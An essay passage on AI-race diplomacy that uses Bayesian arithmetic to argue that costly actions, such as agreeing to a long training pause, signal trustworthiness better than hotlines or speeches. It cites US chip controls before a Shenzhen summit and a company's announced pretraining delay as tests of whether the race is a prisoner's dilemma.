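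Actions that an untrustworthy government would be unlikely to take are better evidence than speeches. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 50% chance that Washington would keep a deal if China did. If 95% of trustworthy governments and 90% of untrustworthy ones would agree to a hotline, Washington's agreement to one would raise Beijing's estimate to just 51%. Agreeing to a long pause that 80% of trustworthy governments would accept, but only 20% of untrustworthy ones, would raise it to 80%. In the Norland example with a 30% risk, where restraint requires an estimate of at least 53%, only the pause would be enough.

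BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reported that the United States tightened its chip controls just before the Shenzhen summit. This move is harder to interpret, because a government would make it if it wanted to win, but also if it was willing to stop and feared that China wasn't.

Companies may provide a test sooner than governments. Anthropic has told its competitors that it won't begin pretraining its next model until January. If they slow down too, that would suggest that fear of each other was part of why they were racing. If they speed up to exploit the gap, the game is more likely to be a prisoner's dilemma. But companies plan large training runs months in advance, so most may carry on as before, which would fit either game.
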